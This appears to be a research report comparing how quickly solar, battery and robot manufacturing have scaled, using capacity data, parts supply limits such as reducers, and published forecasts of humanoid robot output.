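Module capacity doubled about every 1.1 years between mid-2022 and autumn 2025, and nearly tripled in 2024 alone. First Solar makes some of these modules from thin films that need no silicon cells. Most of the other factories depend on imports. When US customs officials detained shipments of components in 2025, the Korean company Qcells had to cut the hours and pay of about 1,000 workers at its Georgia module factories.

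Module assembly could grow without local expertise because companies could bring their own. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi and the American developer Invenergy announced a 5 GW module plant in Ohio in March 2023, and it was making panels about a year later. That is roughly twice as long as in China but still very fast. Other Chinese firms opened American module plants, but some sold them soon afterwards because the law was about to deny subsidies to factories under Chinese control. Trina sold its Texas plant within weeks of starting production.

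### India behind its own barriers

India has also expanded module assembly rapidly behind trade barriers. In April 2022 it imposed a 40% duty on imported modules and a 25% duty on imported cells. The lower rate on cells favoured firms that imported cells and assembled them into modules in India. The government also set aside about $3 billion in production subsidies, mainly for plants that would make cells and wafers as well as modules. Since April 2024, most government-backed solar projects have had to buy modules from manufacturers on a government-approved list, which includes no factories outside India.

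Indian module capacity rose from 38 GW a year in March 2024 to 74 GW a year in March 2025, according to government figures. Module capacity on the government's approved list passed 100 GW a year in August 2025. Cell capacity rose from 9 to 25 GW a year between March 2024 and March 2025, as firms prepared for a similar list for cells that took effect in June 2026. Wafer capacity was only about 2 GW a year.

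A longer series gives a similar result. The IEA estimated that India had 3% of the world's module capacity in 2022, or about 19 GW a year. Growth from that level to 100 GW in August 2025 implies a doubling time of about 1.1 years.

| Industry | Start | End | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US modules | about 8 GW a year (mid-2022) | about 60 GW a year (autumn 2025) | 1.1 |
| Indian modules | 38 GW a year (March 2024) | 100 GW a year (August 2025) | 1.0 |
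| Indian solar cells | 9 GW a year (March 2024) | 25 GW a year (March 2025) | 0.7 |
| US battery cells | about 100 GWh a year (2022) | just over 200 GWh a year (2024) | 2.0 |

Most of these doubling times are shorter than China's because the industries started small. China added roughly 600 GW of module capacity between 2022 and 2024, or 25 GW a month. At that pace, it would have matched the entire American increase in the table in about two months. The United States and India could grow quickly partly because China had a surplus of cells, wafers and machines to sell. Their module records are therefore a precedent for how fast firms can expand final assembly when another country makes the difficult parts.

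Battery cell manufacturing has grown much more slowly in India than solar module manufacturing. In 2021 the government launched a subsidy scheme for 50 GWh a year of cell capacity, but the first Indian plants opened only in 2024, with a little over 5 GWh a year, according to the IEA. The industry is too new for a doubling time to mean much. India supported solar modules in much the same way, so much of the difference is probably because cells are harder to make. Demand was also weaker, because few Indians buy electric cars with large batteries.

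Clean Investment Monitor projects that India's module manufacturing capacity will be around twice domestic demand by 2030. It also found that investment in Indian clean-technology manufacturing rose 17% in 2025, to $11.4 billion, and that most of it went to projects that were not yet fully operational.

### What a factory costs, and how long it takes

The IEA estimated in 2024 that factories for solar modules, wind turbines and batteries typically cost 20–30% more to build per unit of capacity in India than in China, and 70–130% more in the United States and Europe. Individual battery projects suggest a wider gap. Ford's Michigan plant cost $3 billion, or $150 million per GWh of annual capacity. The Chinese plans that GGII counted in early 2026 came to $29 million per GWh, about a fifth as much. This exaggerates the difference, because Ford designed the site for twice the capacity and will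 also assemble battery packs there. At the original 40 GWh a year, it would have cost $75 million per GWh, still more than double the Chinese figure. Chinese companies may also spend more than they announce, and cities often give them cheap land.

Ford announced the Michigan plant in February 2023 and started production three years and eight months later, after pausing construction for about two months and redesigning the project. Alan Clarke, a Ford vice president, told reporters that building a battery factory, a casting plant and a new car assembly system from scratch in under five years was "faster than China speed". CALB and Leapmotor planned to take seven months for their Chinese plant, counting only from groundbreaking. Even allowing for that difference, Ford took several times as long. The gap is smaller in solar because cell and module plants open within a year in most countries.

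Running costs differ less between China and other countries than building costs do. In its 2022 study of solar supply chains, the IEA estimated that Chinese production costs were 10% below India's, 20% below America's and 35% below Europe's. For batteries, American and European costs before subsidies are up to 50% higher than Chinese costs. In another analysis, the IEA attributes half of the gap in cell manufacturing costs to China's efficiency and automation and 30% to cheaper supplies, which leaves a fifth for everything else, including wages and energy prices. The gap in battery pack prices widened between 2022 and 2025, from 20% to 30% for North America and from 25% to 35% for Europe, even as both opened new factories.

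Suppliers also cluster much more densely in China. The IEA counts 26 battery factories in the Shanghai area, with a combined capacity of about 200 GWh a year, and one each around Detroit and Nagoya. The Shanghai area alone had about as much capacity as the whole United States in 2024. If a coating machine fails there, its manufacturer can probably send someone the same day. Europe has a weaker network of suppliers and too few specialised workers, according to an IEA commentary.

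### Which explanations survive

Money alone is not enough to scale up production. Northvolt spent billions of dollars in Skellefteå and never reached a tenth of the plant's nameplate capacity. Money can still determine whether a capable producer builds at all, as LG's dependence on American tax credits suggests.

Protected demand was enough for module assembly to grow fast in two very different countries, but it was not enough for batteries. Northvolt had $50 billion of orders and Tesla needed cells for its own cars, yet neither could quickly make cells in the quantities it had planned.

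Experienced engineers appear to matter most for batteries. By 2024 Korean companies had built over 400 GWh a year of cell capacity outside their home country, compared with 60 GWh for Japanese companies and 30 GWh for Chinese ones. LG's factory in Poland had trouble with yield in its first years, and carmakers including Audi ran short of cells. But LG had working factories in South Korea, engineers it could send to Poland, and profits from other products, and the Polish plant became the largest in Europe. Northvolt had a similar problem but lacked those resources.

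Korean firms' share of the EU market for car batteries has since fallen, from nearly 80% in 2022 to 60% in 2024, and Chinese firms had more than half of the market in 2025. The IEA attributes much of the change to LFP batteries, which Chinese firms make more cheaply. Customers increasingly wanted these instead of the kind the Korean plants made.

The evidence on nearby suppliers is harder to interpret. American and Indian module factories expanded with suppliers thousands of kilometres away, so distance does not prevent growth when parts are standard and easy to ship. Distance seems to matter more for batteries, because engineers have to adjust machines and materials together to raise yield. But places with many suppliers also have many experienced workers, and Korean companies often bring their suppliers abroad with them. None of these cases cleanly separates the effect of nearby suppliers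 from that of experienced workers.

Ford may come closer to doing so. It has CATL's engineers and process but must buy its raw materials outside China, and its American plant is far from most of CATL's suppliers. If the plant's yield rises quickly in 2027, that would mean experienced people can probably make up for much of the distance from suppliers.

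## Robot production so far

Robot makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and about 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated output and growth for five types of robot in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which they wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
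|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Drone output has grown at almost the same pace as Chinese solar output, which doubled every 2.6 years between 2010 and 2025. Humanoid robot output has grown far faster, but that is weak evidence of how fast it will grow in the future. A firm can go from 500 robots a year to 1,000 by hiring more assembly workers, whereas going from 500,000 to 1 million takes new factories and suppliers. Most buyers also want a humanoid for research or publicity, because it can't yet do much useful work. A laboratory needs only a few, so we can't infer much from its orders about how many a warehouse operator would buy.

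Denain and Rivière still give the humanoid trend some weight because humanoid production has grown faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, and humanoid makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines.

They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable because output started from a few thousand units and buyers use the machines for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

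The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, separately counts professional service robots, which do commercial work such as moving goods or cleaning. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put shipments at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24% in a year. At that rate, annual shipments would double in 3.2 years. Nearly half of the robots shipped in 2025 were for transport and logistics.

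### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots shipped in 2025. Omdia counted about 13,000, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). The count in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch's figure. Chinese state media figures quoted in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) imply about 18,000.

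Humanoid robot production is hard to measure partly because it is unclear which robots to count. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells some robots with a humanlike head and torso on a wheeled base. Its rival Unitree argues that these are not humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

Every count of humanoid robot shipments shows rapid growth in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, up from 5,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

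Counterpoint then counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, so they were doubling roughly every eight months. Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 for the whole year looks low, since makers could reach it even if they shipped fewer robots in the fourth quarter than in the third.

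Counterpoint's market shares imply that UBTECH's shipments rose from about 500 humanoids a quarter in the first half to about 3,200 in the third quarter, accounting for more than half of the industry's increase. A new range of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions contributed to the rise. AgiBot's quarterly shipments seem to have fallen slightly over the same period.

In the first half of 2026, entertainment and performance accounted for 33.6% of humanoid shipments, and research and data production for 27%. Data production means operating robots to record movements that developers use to train other robots, so some of the demand for humanoids comes from the effort to make them useful. Guiding and serving the public accounted for 19%, manufacturing for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%. Manufacturers and logistics firms together received about 3,900 humanoids in those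 six months.

Smart Analytics Global instead reports that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of shipments. The two firms may classify uses differently, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers is arguably in commercial use. Counterpoint's finer categories are more informative. Its analyst Ethan Qi said factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, and he expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

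### Targets and deliveries

Humanoid robot makers plan to build far more robots than they have delivered so far. Agility Robotics, an American maker, aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant in Oregon, but Denain and Rivière put the plant's current output at 150 to 500 a year. Elon Musk said in early 2025 that Tesla hoped to make about 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports that Tesla, Figure AI and Agility each shipped 150 to 500. Tesla's shipments were at most a tenth of its target, though it may have built more robots for its own use.

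Chinese firms have come closer to meeting their plans. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for its industrial Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It shipped roughly 4,100 humanoids of all kinds in the first nine months, but an unknown share were its new reception robots, so it could still miss the Walker S target. AgiBot had made 20,000 robots in total by September 2026 and shipped about 9,700 of them in the first half of that year.

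Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030. At that rate, shipments would double about every 16 months, less than half the recent pace.

### Industrial arms in China

Industrial robot arms in China are a better test of the solar benchmark than humanoids, because the arms already work and the country has supported the industry for years. The government made robots a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and many cities subsidised robot makers and buyers. Arm makers were also close to the world's largest concentration of electronics and car factories, which bought their robots and supplied parts.

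| Year | Industrial robots installed in China | Doubling time since the row above (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 15,000 | – |
| 2015 | about 69,000 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | about 268,000 | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 295,000 | 22 |
| 2025 | 354,000 | 3.8 |

The figures up to 2021 come from IFR's earlier annual reports. The 2024 figure comes from Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), and the last figure comes from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Installations doubled every 3.3 years on average over the fifteen years, slightly more slowly than solar, but nearly all of that growth happened before 2022 or in 2025.

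The consultancy Deloitte described worldwide robot sales as flat at roughly 500,000 a year since 2021. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, 2% fewer than in the record year of 2022, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). Sales then rose 11% in 2025, to just over 600,000. At the average growth rate since 2022, sales would take about 25 years to double. Epoch's figure of eight years is closer to the longer trend, since installations more than doubled in the decade to 2024.

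China accounted for all the growth in 2025. The rest of the world installed about 246,000 robots, almost exactly as many as in 2024. American installations rose 12%, but Japan's fell 19% and Germany's 8%. Installations in the European Union as a whole fell 11% (Popa 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

Demand limited robot production in the flat years, not a shortage of factories or parts. Chinese suppliers increased their domestic sales from about 20,000 robots in 2015 to 195,000 in 2025, doubling every three years, largely by taking customers from Japanese and European firms. Deloitte reports that the average price of an industrial robot fell between 2018 and 2024, which would be unlikely if robots had been scarce.

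One reason is that manufacturers mostly buy robot arms when they build or refit a production line, so sales follow investment in other industries. Brazil's car industry installed more than three times as many robots in 2025 as in 2024, probably because Chinese carmakers were opening plants there. South Korea has bought about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, and IFR expects sales to rise there only when new car plants need more robots.

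Besides the arm, the customer also has to pay for someone to design the gripper, parts feeder and safety barriers, program the movements and connect everything to the factory's existing machines. The full installation often costs two or three times as much as the arm. If the arm accounts for a third of the total, halving its price makes the installation only a sixth cheaper. Deloitte lists this integration work as a main obstacle, along with poor data and the need to protect workers nearby. Solar panels also need mounting and wiring, but that work varies little between installations.

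Most robot arms in Chinese factories are fixed machines that repeat one task, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. These arms suit factories that make large numbers of a product without changing its design. Many of those factories already have them, so replacements make up a growing share of sales. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by a little over 400,000 in 2025, or about 9%, to 5 million. Factories installed 600,000 that year, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

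IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would mean a doubling time of more than nine years. It expects AI to make robots easier to program and suitable for more tasks. If AI removed most of the integration work, demand could grow much faster than it has since 2021. The history of fixed arms doesn't show how much faster, but it suggests that subsidies and nearby suppliers are not enough for rapid growth when customers have few new uses for the product.

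### What goes into a humanoid

A humanoid needs a motor at each powered joint and an encoder to measure the joint's angle. Torque sensors measure how hard the joint is pushing, so the robot can grip a box without crushing it. Some joints use a screw to turn the motor's rotation into straight-line motion. The onboard computer uses cameras and motion sensors to track where the robot is and detect whether it is falling.

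Many of these parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. If each carried a 2 kWh battery, the million robots would need 2 GWh of cells, about a thousandth of what the world made in 2025.

Other parts would run short at higher volumes. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world currently makes enough torque sensors for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough high-resolution encoders for about the same number. Current output of planetary roller screws, which carry heavy loads in some humanoids' legs, is enough for 1.5 million, and that of servo motors for about 4.5 million. These are probably underestimates, because public data on these parts is incomplete.

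Some parts could also become scarce in one country while the world has enough. According to MERICS, Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. Most large Chinese humanoid makers also rely on Nvidia's chips and software, which the US government could restrict. Makers outside China need rare-earth magnets for their motors, and China dominates the supply.

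### Reducers and the ceiling of 500,000

Reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints, are the components closest to limiting robot production. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns the joint once for every 100 turns of the motor and, because of friction, multiplies the torque by slightly less than 100.

Humanoids use three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a central gear, which drives several smaller gears around the inside of a toothed ring. It is strong and efficient, and suits load-bearing joints such as those in the thighs. In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft rolls a disc with rounded lobes around a ring of pins. If the ring has 40 pins and the disc has 39 lobes, the disc advances by one lobe for each turn of the shaft, which gives a ratio of 39 to 1. Many lobes share the load, so this type withstands shocks well.

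In a strain wave reducer, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the cup's teeth outwards against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, a ratio of 100 to 1. The reducer is compact and has almost no play, so it suits wrists and other tight spaces, but the cup must flex millions of times without cracking.

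The ceiling on humanoid output comes from dividing the yearly supply of each part by the number in each robot.

| Type of reducer | World output a year | Number in each humanoid | Humanoids a year that the supply allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | about 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Every robot in this calculation needs all three types of reducer, so the scarcest type limits production to about 500,000 robots a year. Doubling the output of planetary reducers alone would not raise that limit, because there would still be too few cycloidal reducers.

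The real ceiling could be lower, because Denain and Rivière assume that humanoids get the whole world supply of reducers, which industrial arms also use. If arms and other machines kept half of the cycloidal supply, makers could build only 250,000 humanoids a year. But the parts list describes one fairly simple design, and a different design could raise the ceiling by using more of whichever reducer type was plentiful.

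Even a ceiling of 500,000 is about 30 times the output of 2025. If shipments reached 50,000 in 2026 and kept doubling every eight months, they would reach that ceiling in a little over two years, assuming reducer makers added no capacity in the meantime. But those makers are expanding, and Denain and Rivière think current plans could double reducer output by 2028. Reducers must be machined to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese suppliers accept lower margins than the established Japanese firms and are close enough to robot makers to test and change designs quickly.

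Polysilicon production held back the solar industry for a year or two and then caught up. Reducer production may follow the same pattern, because reducers are made mostly of steel and many firms know how to cut gears. But nobody has yet needed tens of millions of them for humanoids, so it is uncertain how long a new reducer plant would take to reach good yields at that scale.

### The effect of dexterous hands

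Denain and Rivière's design has simple hands, but they estimate that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, the motor units that move a joint, in each hand. They expect reducer demand per robot to triple or more if most makers adopt hands that complex. If demand for every type of reducer tripled, the production ceiling would fall from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 170,000.

Finger reducers are much smaller than the ones in legs and arms, so the extra demand would fall mainly on a few small types. If a robot had 100 finger actuators and each needed its own strain wave reducer, the robot would use 112 reducers instead of 12. Today's 12 million would be enough for only about 107,000 such robots, even if existing plants could switch to the small sizes. Some hands use cables or tiny screws to move the fingers instead, which would shift the shortage to other parts.

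Makers have produced few advanced hands so far. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink, which describes itself as a market leader, has made over 15,000, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That is enough for about 7,500 humanoids with two hands each.

A robot that carries boxes or sorts parcels may not need such hands. Denain and Rivière also point out that better software can make up for simple hardware, as when the American company Physical Intelligence used plain grippers for high-precision tasks. A warehouse robot with two grippers is much easier to make in large numbers than one that can thread cables through a car door, so the number of robots the parts industry can support depends partly on which jobs robots do first.

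### Building a robot factory

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière use it as their main reference for robot factories, because assembling a car resembles assembling a humanoid more than making a solar cell or battery does. They estimate that a Chinese robot factory would take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more.

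Tesla already had a finished design and a working factory in California, and the Shanghai government helped it get land, loans and permits quickly. Trial production in Shanghai began well before full output. A humanoid maker that is still changing its design every year would probably take longer to reach steady production, even if its factory were built just as fast.

Western firms could save time by converting car plants. A full refit of an American assembly plant can take six to ten months. Denain and Rivière cite Ford's factory in Louisville, Kentucky, which covers 3 million square feet and took eight to ten months to convert from petrol to electric vehicles. Conversion would save less time in China, where building a new plant takes about as long as a refit.

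The floor space estimate is based on RoboFab's 70,000 square feet. If the plant reached 60% of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year, it would make about 0.09 per square foot, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At that rate, making a million humanoids a year would take about 11 million square feet, or slightly less than four times the floor space of the Louisville plant. The similarity to car factories makes the estimate plausible, but RoboFab's actual output per square foot is 12 to 40 times lower.

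If the estimate is roughly right, a lack of buildings would not delay production for long. The car industry already has many times that much floor space, and some of it goes unused when car sales fall. Reducers and other parts could well take longer to get than a building.

### Warnings of a humanoid bubble

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned in November 2025 that too many firms were making similar humanoids. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, called for a balance between fast growth and the risk of a bubble, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cina, la corsa ai robot umanoidi rischia di trasformarsi in una bolla*. China had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Yicai Global's *China's Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026) reports that Li again warned against blind expansion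 in August 2026.

On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published broader guidelines against blind investment in new technologies. The two bodies criticised local governments for copying each other's projects, but kept humanoids among the products in which they want more AI, according to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides* (2026).

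The Chinese government is trying to slow the rush into robotics while also helping to fund it. MERICS reports that new state venture funds will put 1 trillion yuan (€120 billion) into robotics and other emerging technologies over 20 years. Some provinces and cities cover up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts on humanoid robots.

A *Beijing Daily* commentary of September 2026 compared the rush into robots with earlier overbuilding in solar panels, lithium batteries and electric cars. It said some places had built industrial parks before they had an industry, and preferred assembling whole robots to developing the difficult parts. But a bankrupt solar factory could keep running under a new owner because its panels still produced useful electricity. Humanoid makers would have less demand to rely on if investors and research buyers lost interest before the robots could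 do enough paid work.

Investors have already become more cautious. Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026, and they soon fell more than 50% from their peak, according to The Business Times' *‘How many will survive?’* (2026). Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 56% in the first nine months of the year, but its profit before one-off items fell 19% as it spent more on research and sales. A fall in share price reflects the first investors' expectations more than the robots, but it makes it harder for companies waiting to list to raise money.

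Humanoids in Chinese factories are still half as efficient as people, according to UBTECH's founder, and MERICS finds that most of them are in small trials, doing limited tasks. In many promotional videos, the robots are pre-programmed or remotely controlled. Robots are harder to keep reliable in shops than in laboratories, because the goods keep changing and the robots may have to work around the clock.

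The price is also too high for most factory jobs. A Chinese industrial humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, calculates that a buyer could justify paying 160,000 yuan if the robot replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and has to pay for itself within two years. A robot that does half as much as a person on a single shift would save 40,000 yuan a year, so the buyer could justify 80,000. Working a second shift would raise that to 160,000, not counting repairs and electricity.

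State Grid, a Chinese state-owned utility, ordered 6.8 billion yuan ($1 billion) worth of humanoids, two-armed robots and other types, and the delivery companies China Post and SF Express are putting humanoids into their logistics centres. Morgan Stanley analyst Sheng Zhong expected projects that began testing in the first half of 2026 to lead to wider adoption from the second half. Repeat orders from these companies would be much better evidence of lasting demand than another year of fast-growing shipments to theme parks and laboratories.

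## How forecasts of robot growth use the solar and battery record

Forecasters of robot production mostly set aside today's weak demand. They assume that robots can do most manual work, so buyers would take as many as factories could make, and estimate how fast production would then grow. The result depends heavily on how long output takes to double. Makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output would have to double 9.3 times to reach 10 million a year.

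| Pace | Doubling time | Years to reach 10 million humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese solar and battery factories (middle of the commonly quoted range) | 2.5 years | 23 |
| Solar wafers in the boom of 2020–2023 | 1.5 years | 14 |
| A fully automated economy, on some estimates | 1 year | 9 |
| Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 6 months | under 5 |

An industry rarely grows at one pace for that long. If humanoid output kept doubling every eight months, it would take a little over three years to reach 500,000 a year, roughly the most that today's supply of reducers allows. If output then doubled every 2.5 years, it would reach 10 million about 14 years from the start. If it doubled every year, it would get there in under eight. The timeline therefore depends most on the pace of the later doublings, when makers need new factories and suppliers.

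Four works from 2025 and 2026 estimate how fast robot production could grow. Two use the growth or falling cost of solar panels as evidence. The other two rely mainly on wartime production and on government statistics about what industries buy from each other.

### Solar's learning rate and converted car plants

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), uses solar's learning rate to estimate what a robot would cost, and car production to estimate how many robots the world could make. He puts the current price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and production at perhaps 10,000 a year. Solar power has become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, near the middle of the range for other industries, and he applies the same rate to robots. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would lower the price to about $10,700, roughly what it costs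 to make a car. At ITRPV's solar learning rate of 26%, the price would fall to about $4,900.

Todd thinks the cost of a humanoid robot could eventually fall to about $2,000, because it contains only a tenth as much material as a car, though some parts are harder to make. A $10,000 robot would cost about 40 cents an hour if it worked around the clock for three years. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that to fall about threefold a year. A robot would then cost less than $1 an hour, and he thinks buyers could soon want a billion of them a year.

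A learning rate predicts the cost at a given level of production, but not how many years the industry will take to reach that level. Todd estimates the speed from car factories instead. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If these factories were converted to make 80 kg robots and produced half as many kilograms a year, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years, since car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

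Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would mean doubling production every 3.6 months. Neither the solar nor the battery industry has grown nearly that fast, so the estimate depends on the car plants being suitable for robots.

Estimating output from floor space gives a much lower figure than estimating it from weight. If humanoid factories roughly match car plants in output per square foot, as Denain and Rivière estimate, the plants that now make 90 million cars would make about 80 million humanoids, a tenth of Todd's figure. A robot weighs much less than a car, but workers still have to assemble and test all its joints. Parts supply is a bigger constraint. With six planetary reducers in each robot, a billion humanoids would need 2,000 times as many reducers as the world now makes.

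A reader commenting on Todd's post made a similar objection, writing that car factories depend on several layers of suppliers and that robots need far more precise joints and much longer calibration than cars. The reader thought getting from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years, but gave no calculation. Todd had already said that a component such as a sensor might become the bottleneck, and had asked people who know manufacturing for more information.

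The solar and battery record supports the reader's point about suppliers. American companies opened module factories quickly because they could import the cells, but no one could have supplied enough reducers for a billion robots in the same way. If car plants can't switch to making robots, Todd expects a much slower expansion. If robot output doubled every year, as Tesla's car output did for several years, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years.

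### Wartime production

Denain and Rivière also use war as a precedent, but they measure how much faster production grew by comparing growth before and after a demand shock in six cases. The last column of the table gives the growth rate after the shock as a doubling time.

| Case | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 |
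| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 |

FPV (first-person-view) drones carry a camera that lets the pilot steer from the drone's viewpoint. Their production started in small workshops, with no conventional factories, and rose to more than 2 million a year.

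An industry that doubles its output every two to three years grows by 26% to 41% a year. Five of the six cases grew faster than that after the shock, and only drones grew at about the average pace of Chinese solar. This is partly because wartime governments wanted everything the factories could make, whereas solar firms depended for years on subsidies that governments kept changing.

Peacetime growth nearly matched wartime growth when demand was strong enough. World wafer output grew by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2020 and 2023, almost as fast as shell production. Chinese battery cell output grew by a factor of 2.2 a year between 2020 and 2022, faster than Soviet tank production. These booms were short, and the battery boom began in a weak year, but they suggest that the long-run solar average understates how fast factory output can grow when orders are plentiful.

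Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. That range comes from the cases they consider most comparable and excludes synthetic rubber, where the multiplier was more than 4, and drones, where it was only 1.2. Applied to robots, the range implies that production would double every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for mature types such as arms. An industry growing at solar's average rate would double every 8 to 14 months after a similar shock.

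They then imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when they expect humanoid output to be about 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime growth would raise it to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. They lower this estimate after considering factories and parts, because makers would spend much of 2028 building plants and have only about two years of full-speed production.

| Yearly output by the end of 2030 (millions) | From wartime growth rates | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Upper end |
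|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | over 15 |
| Four-legged robots | 15–60 | 2–5 | 8–15 | 20 |
| Drones | 150–600 | 100–200 | 300–500 | 1,000 |

Finding enough workers would probably not be the main obstacle to expanding robot production. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, which are modest numbers by the car industry's standards.

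Reducers are a more serious problem. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Doing that in three years would mean doubling output every seven to eleven months. Polysilicon producers, who also had to catch up with a boom further down their supply chain, roughly tripled their capacity between 2022 and 2025. Reducer makers may well grow faster, because they start from a smaller base and their plants don't need the distillation columns and gas recovery of a polysilicon plant. CATL raised its cell sales about tenfold between 2015 and 2018, but a single firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which a whole industry cannot do. The upper half of the humanoid range therefore requires parts suppliers to grow faster than the solar industry's slowest stage did.

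Denain and Rivière acknowledge that relying on wartime precedents could also make forecasts too low or too high. Demand for robots that could replace much manual labour might be far larger than demand for tanks, and would attract more capital. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Even with that power and plenty of public money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

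### How long it takes machines to earn back their cost

Forethought estimates how fast robot production could grow from the cost of factories and robots. It first divides capital in US manufacturing by yearly value added, which gives a doubling time of about two years. The note prints this formula inverted but uses it correctly in its examples. If each new machine started work immediately and its owners reinvested what it produced, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years.

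Forethought then adjusts this two-year doubling time. It may be too optimistic, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and about half the cost of making capital goods goes to human labour. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought thinks AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. It concludes that the number of robots could double in a year or less.

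Its second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That calculation leaves out much of the cost of building new factories. A robot maker today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the factory has to pay for itself in about one year, so each robot's price must include ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building factories in weeks instead of years would also be very expensive. Forethought lengthens the estimate to one to two years to account for both costs. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose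 salaries are part of a robot's price. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

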